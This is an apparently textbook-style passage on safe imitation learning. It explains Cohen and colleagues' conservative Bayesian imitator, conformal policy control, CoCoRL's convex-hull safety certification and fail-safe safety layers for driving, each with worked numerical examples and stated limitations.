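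### An imitator that underestimates

The imitator in the bed-rail example erred by giving some probability to an action the nurse would never take. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator that avoids this by deliberately underestimating the probability of every action. The leftover probability is the chance that it asks the demonstrator to act instead.

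Their conservative Bayesian imitator keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator's policy, not over rewards. At each step it does the following:

1. Rank the models by posterior probability. Keep each model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models above it.
2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
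3. Take each action with that lowest probability.
4. If these probabilities add up to less than 1, use the remainder to ask the demonstrator to choose the action.

Here α is a small number that sets how many models the imitator considers. Suppose it considers two. One predicts that the nurse lifts by hand 70% of the time and uses a hoist 30% of the time, and the other predicts 60% and 40%. The imitator then lifts by hand 60% of the time, uses the hoist 30% of the time and asks the nurse 10% of the time. If it also considers a third model, which predicts that she never uses the hoist, the imitator never chooses the hoist on its own and asks 40% of the time.

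As long as the nurse's true policy is among the kept models, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action itself than the nurse would be. It asks her to choose with probability θ. Counting the actions she chooses when asked, each action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if she always acted. This is the likelihood-ratio limit with c = 1 + θ. If θ is 1% at each of 50 steps, a harm that has a 0.1% chance when the nurse always acts has at most about a 0.16% chance with the imitator.

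Cohen and colleagues prove two results about how long this protection lasts and how often the imitator has to ask. Let w be the prior probability of the demonstrator's true policy and |A| the number of actions. Then

Pr[ the true policy is always among the kept models ] ≥ 1 − α/w

E[ Σ_t θ_t³ ] ≤ |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

The first probability is over everything that happens while the imitator runs. The second result implies that θ must shrink over time, because the sum of its cubes would otherwise be infinite. The imitator may still ask infinitely many questions. For example, if θ were 1/√t at step t, the sum of the cubes would stay below 3, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and would keep asking after that.

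The main theorem concerns any bad event within the first t steps. Let p be its probability when the demonstrator always acts, s the right-hand side of the query bound, and x = t²s/(27p). The probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true policy is always among the kept models is at most

t²s / ( ln x − 3·ln ln(1 + x^(1/3)) )³

This approaches zero as p does, so events that are unlikely enough under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. The theorem does not assume that the environment resets after a mistake or that harm has an upper limit. Earlier theory of imitation learning assumed repeated episodes, with a reset after each one. The theorem does assume that the demonstrator's policy and the environment treat an action the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it.

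Cohen and colleagues tried the method on a toy problem. An assistant at a travel agency chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients, who leave if the choices stop matching their tastes. The imitator considers 531,441 models of the assistant. In 20 trials of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of about 487 questions, or about 4% of the times a client needed a restaurant, and no client left.

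The numerical bounds are much weaker than these results. With α = 10⁻¹⁴ and equal prior probabilities, the true policy has at most about a five-in-a-billion chance of dropping out of the kept models. But the limit on the sum of cubed query probabilities is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the imitator could ask at every one of the 32,768 steps without exceeding it. The bound on bad events falls below 1% only if the event's probability under the assistant is less than about 1 in 10 to the power of 10²⁰. The theorem proves that the method eventually works, but an engineer cannot use it to work out how safe a particular robot is.

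These results require the demonstrator's policy to be among the models the imitator considers. That set can be very large, such as all programs that run in linear time, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no computational model of a person will be exact. In the hoist example, if every model the imitator keeps wrongly predicts that the nurse uses the hoist at least 30% of the time, the imitator uses it that often without asking. An engineer also has to choose α without knowing w. A smaller α makes the true policy less likely to drop out, but raises the limit on the number of questions, which grows as 1/α³.

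In the paper on KL penalties, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary base policy with this imitator. This fixes the problem with the bed rail because the conservative imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted policy does, assuming the trusted policy is among the kept models. The learner's KL divergence from the trusted policy is therefore no larger than its divergence from the imitator. If the models disagree completely, however, the imitator gives every action a probability of zero, so no policy is close to it and the agent has to ask for help. Cohen and colleagues could not test this because exact Bayesian imitation takes too much computation and nobody has a suitable approximation yet.

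### Using data to set the permitted distance

In all these methods, someone has to choose how far the learner may depart from the trusted policy. A user is more likely to know what rate of harm is tolerable than what value of c or q would achieve it. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, calculate the permitted distance from the tolerable rate of harm. Their method regulates a policy that another algorithm has already optimised:

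1. Run the safe policy and record its actions and the loss from each one, such as 1 for breaking a safety rule and 0 otherwise. Set some of this data aside for calibration.
2. Optimise a new policy with any training method.
3. For a given number β, define a clipped policy whose probabilities are proportional to min( π_new(a | s), β·π_safe(a | s) ).
4. Start with a small β, reweight the calibration losses to estimate the clipped policy's average loss, and increase β for as long as the estimate is within the user's tolerance.

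A very small β reproduces the safe policy, and a very large β reproduces the optimised policy. Suppose a medical assistant can give cautious or bold answers. The safe policy gives bold answers 2% of the time and the optimised policy 80%. Only bold answers ever break a safety rule, and 30% of them do.

| β | Share of bold answers | Answers that break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 9% | 2.7% |
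| 5 | 33% | 10% |
| 40 | 80% | 24% |

If the user tolerates 10%, the best choice is β = 5. Bold answers are then almost 17 times as common as under the safe policy, rather than at most 5 times, because the clipped probabilities have to be scaled up to add to one. So β cannot be used as c in the likelihood-ratio argument. The method instead relies on the estimated loss, which takes the scaling into account.

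With finite data, the method adds a safety margin by including one imaginary answer with the worst possible loss and the largest plausible weight. With 1,000 calibration answers in exactly the proportions above, the margin makes the method stop at a β of about 4, where 8.6% of answers break a rule. To apply the limit, the assistant generates answers from the optimised policy, accepts every cautious answer and one bold answer in ten, and tries again after each rejection. This takes extra computation, but the developer can change the tolerance without retraining.

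The guarantee concerns an average. If ε is the user's tolerance and B the largest possible loss, Prinster and colleagues prove that

average loss ≤ ε + max(ε, B − ε) · ν

where ν measures how much the chosen β changes when one calibration example changes, as a fraction of β. With ε = 0.1, B = 1 and ν = 0.05, the limit is 14.5%. This extra term accounts for the fact that the method uses the same data to choose β and to estimate the loss. Searching from the safest policy outwards and stopping at the first failure also helps, since the method never jumps to a distant policy whose estimate happens to look good.

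The average is over both the situations the agent meets and the draw of the calibration data, so a particular developer could still get a bad result. If nine in ten calibration sets led to a policy with a loss of 5% and the tenth led to one of 55%, the average would still be 10%. A Seldonian test, by contrast, limits the probability of returning a policy that exceeds the tolerance. Prinster and colleagues say that stronger guarantees need more assumptions or more conservative bounds.

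The theorem also assumes that the safe policy's own average loss is within the tolerance, that the kinds of situation do not change, and that the method can compute exact weights. Exact weights would take too much computation, so the algorithm approximates them. The experiments therefore provide evidence about the approximation.

In one experiment, a learner selected training examples from three data sets, on robot arm movements, aircraft wings and healthcare use. An artificial rule forbade some of the examples. The method kept the rate of violations at the chosen 20%, and the learner's predictions still improved. In some cases the limited learner predicted better than one without the limit, perhaps because the limited learner wasted fewer choices on forbidden examples.

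Another experiment used a small language model to design sequences of 32 symbols, an artificial task that resembles protein design. Without the method, over 80% of the model's proposals soon became infeasible. With it, the infeasible share followed the user's tolerance, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit. This is good evidence that the method can control a rate of failure over several rounds of training. But a tolerance of 60% is far higher than a hospital would accept, and the failures in this experiment were simulated and harmed nobody.

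A further test on medical question answering used a related method that removes doubtful claims from answers a language model has already written. The method kept the share of false claims at or below the target. Because it did not regulate a policy, the test gives little evidence of how the clipping would work for a medical assistant.

### Combining safe demonstrations

A learner can use several trusted policies together to certify behaviour as safe, even if none of them shows that behaviour alone. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoCoRL, a method for demonstrators who follow the same safety rules but have different goals. At a road junction, for example, one driver turns left and another right, but both keep their distance from other cars.

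CoCoRL assumes that each safety rule limits a cost that is linear in the policy's feature counts. It then certifies as safe every policy whose feature counts lie in the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the demonstrators' feature counts.

Suppose there are two features, and the demonstrators' counts are (2, 0) and (0, 2). A policy with counts of (1, 1) lies halfway between them, so its cost under every rule is the average of theirs. Both of their costs are within the limit, so the average is too. A policy with counts of (2, 1) lies outside the hull. A rule capping the sum of the counts at 2 would allow both demonstrations but forbid this policy, so CoCoRL cannot certify it. CoCoRL also cannot certify (0.5, 0.5), because some rules set a minimum, such as how often a robot must check a patient's straps.

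The method does not require knowing the rules, how many there are, or what each demonstrator wanted. Lindner and colleagues prove that no set larger than the hull is safe under every set of rules that fits the demonstrations. For a new task, the agent looks for the best policy inside the hull. Like the learner that matches the demonstrator under all rewards, it can search freely because the guarantee covers every policy in the hull at once.

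In practice, the agent estimates each demonstrator's counts from recordings. If there are n rules and k demonstrators, and costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, Hoeffding's inequality shows that every policy in the estimated hull exceeds each limit by at most ε, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the recordings, if each demonstrator provides at least

ln(nk/δ) / ( 2ε²(1−γ)² )

recordings. With three rules, ten demonstrators, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, this is 320 recordings per demonstrator, on a scale where the total cost cannot exceed 10. For ε = 0.1, it is about 32,000. (The theorem in the paper has the number of features in place of one factor of 1/(1−γ), which would give 256 instead of 320 with eight features.)

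Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with methods based on inverse reinforcement learning in 10×10 grid worlds with limits on how often the agent could visit certain cells. CoCoRL always returned safe policies, even when the goals or the randomness of the moves changed, while none of the other methods learned to be reliably safe. Lindner and colleagues also prove that, in some tasks with safety limits, every reward an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm could infer has an unsafe optimal policy. This is because a safety limit can make it best to randomise, for example by using a fast but restricted route on half of all trips, but a reward without a limit always has an optimal policy that never randomises.

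In a driving simulation, CoCoRL learned from cars turning left and right, then drove straight on safely. It also stayed safe when the other drivers became more aggressive. It needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well. When the optimiser found no policy inside the hull, the car used a default controller that stopped before the junction and received no reward. All the demonstrations came from simulated drivers that obeyed the rules, so the experiments do not test what happens when people make mistakes.

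Like a reward posterior, CoCoRL has difficulty with missing features, such as grip pressure. Its guarantee also limits the average cost rather than the chance that a single run goes badly.

### Filtering actions before they happen

A safety layer is a filter between the policy and the robot that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. Geiger and Straehle (2022) built one for learned driving policies in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*. The filter allows an action only if some trusted fallback manoeuvre, such as emergency braking, would still avoid a collision afterwards, even if the other drivers behaved in the worst possible way.

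The learner can choose from a continuous range of actions, so the filter cannot check them all. It checks a finite number and uses a limit on how quickly the outcome can change with the action to determine which nearby actions are also safe. For example, if an action leaves a safety margin of 2 metres, and changing the action by one unit can reduce the margin by at most 4 metres, then all actions within half a unit are also safe.

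This limit can become very strict over longer periods. If a difference between two situations can grow by 10% per step, it can grow by a factor of about 117 (1.1⁵⁰) over 50 steps. With a margin of 2 metres and an initial rate of 1 metre per unit, one check would cover only actions within 0.017 units.

Geiger and Straehle show that adding the filter only after training can make imitation much worse, because the filter may lead the car into situations the policy wasn't trained for. The error can then grow with the square of the length of the run, whereas it grows only in proportion to the length if the policy trains with the filter in place. On recorded highway traffic, their method came close to the imitation performance of policies without a filter.

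A correct safety layer guarantees safety on every run. It needs a model of how the car and its surroundings respond to each action, assumed limits on what other drivers can do, and a definition of a safe state. These are easier to provide when the harm is a collision than when it is a patient's discomfort. If the road is icier than the model allows for, a braking manoeuvre that the safety layer classified as safe may end in a crash.

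### How much the learner can improve

The limit that controls harm also restricts improvement, as in the earlier example of an excellent but rare lift. If the trusted policy never reaches an outcome, the learned policy cannot reach it either.

How large C can be depends on how safe the trusted policy is:

largest C that guarantees the limit = tolerable chance of harm / trusted policy's chance of harm

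With a tolerance of 1%, a trusted policy that causes harm in 0.1% of runs allows C = 10, but one that causes harm in 0.5% of runs allows only C = 2. If the trusted policy causes harm in 2% of runs, even an exact copy of it exceeds the tolerance. A learner might do better by dropping the trusted policy's harmful actions, but the likelihood-ratio argument does not identify them.

CoCoRL has a similar limit. If the new task's reward is linear in the same features, the best return inside the hull is never higher than the best demonstrator's, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. CoCoRL's advantage over choosing one of the demonstrators is that it can find a new policy when the environment changes or when the reward depends on something other than these features. The conservative imitator is not designed to improve on the demonstrator.

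The learner also inherits faults that nobody has noticed. In the CoCoRL example, suppose the true rule is that the two counts may add up to at most 2, and someone wrongly includes an unsafe demonstration at (4, 4). The hull then contains (2, 2), which breaks the rule. The conservative imitator cannot recognise a nurse's bad habit as a mistake, and conformal policy control can detect only the harms that its loss measures.

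An engineer who wants more improvement can proceed in stages, as Daedalus does. If a deployed policy again causes harm in less than 0.1% of runs, it can become the new trusted policy, and the next policy can again use C = 10. At each stage, she needs another 2,995 harmless runs to show with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 0.1%.
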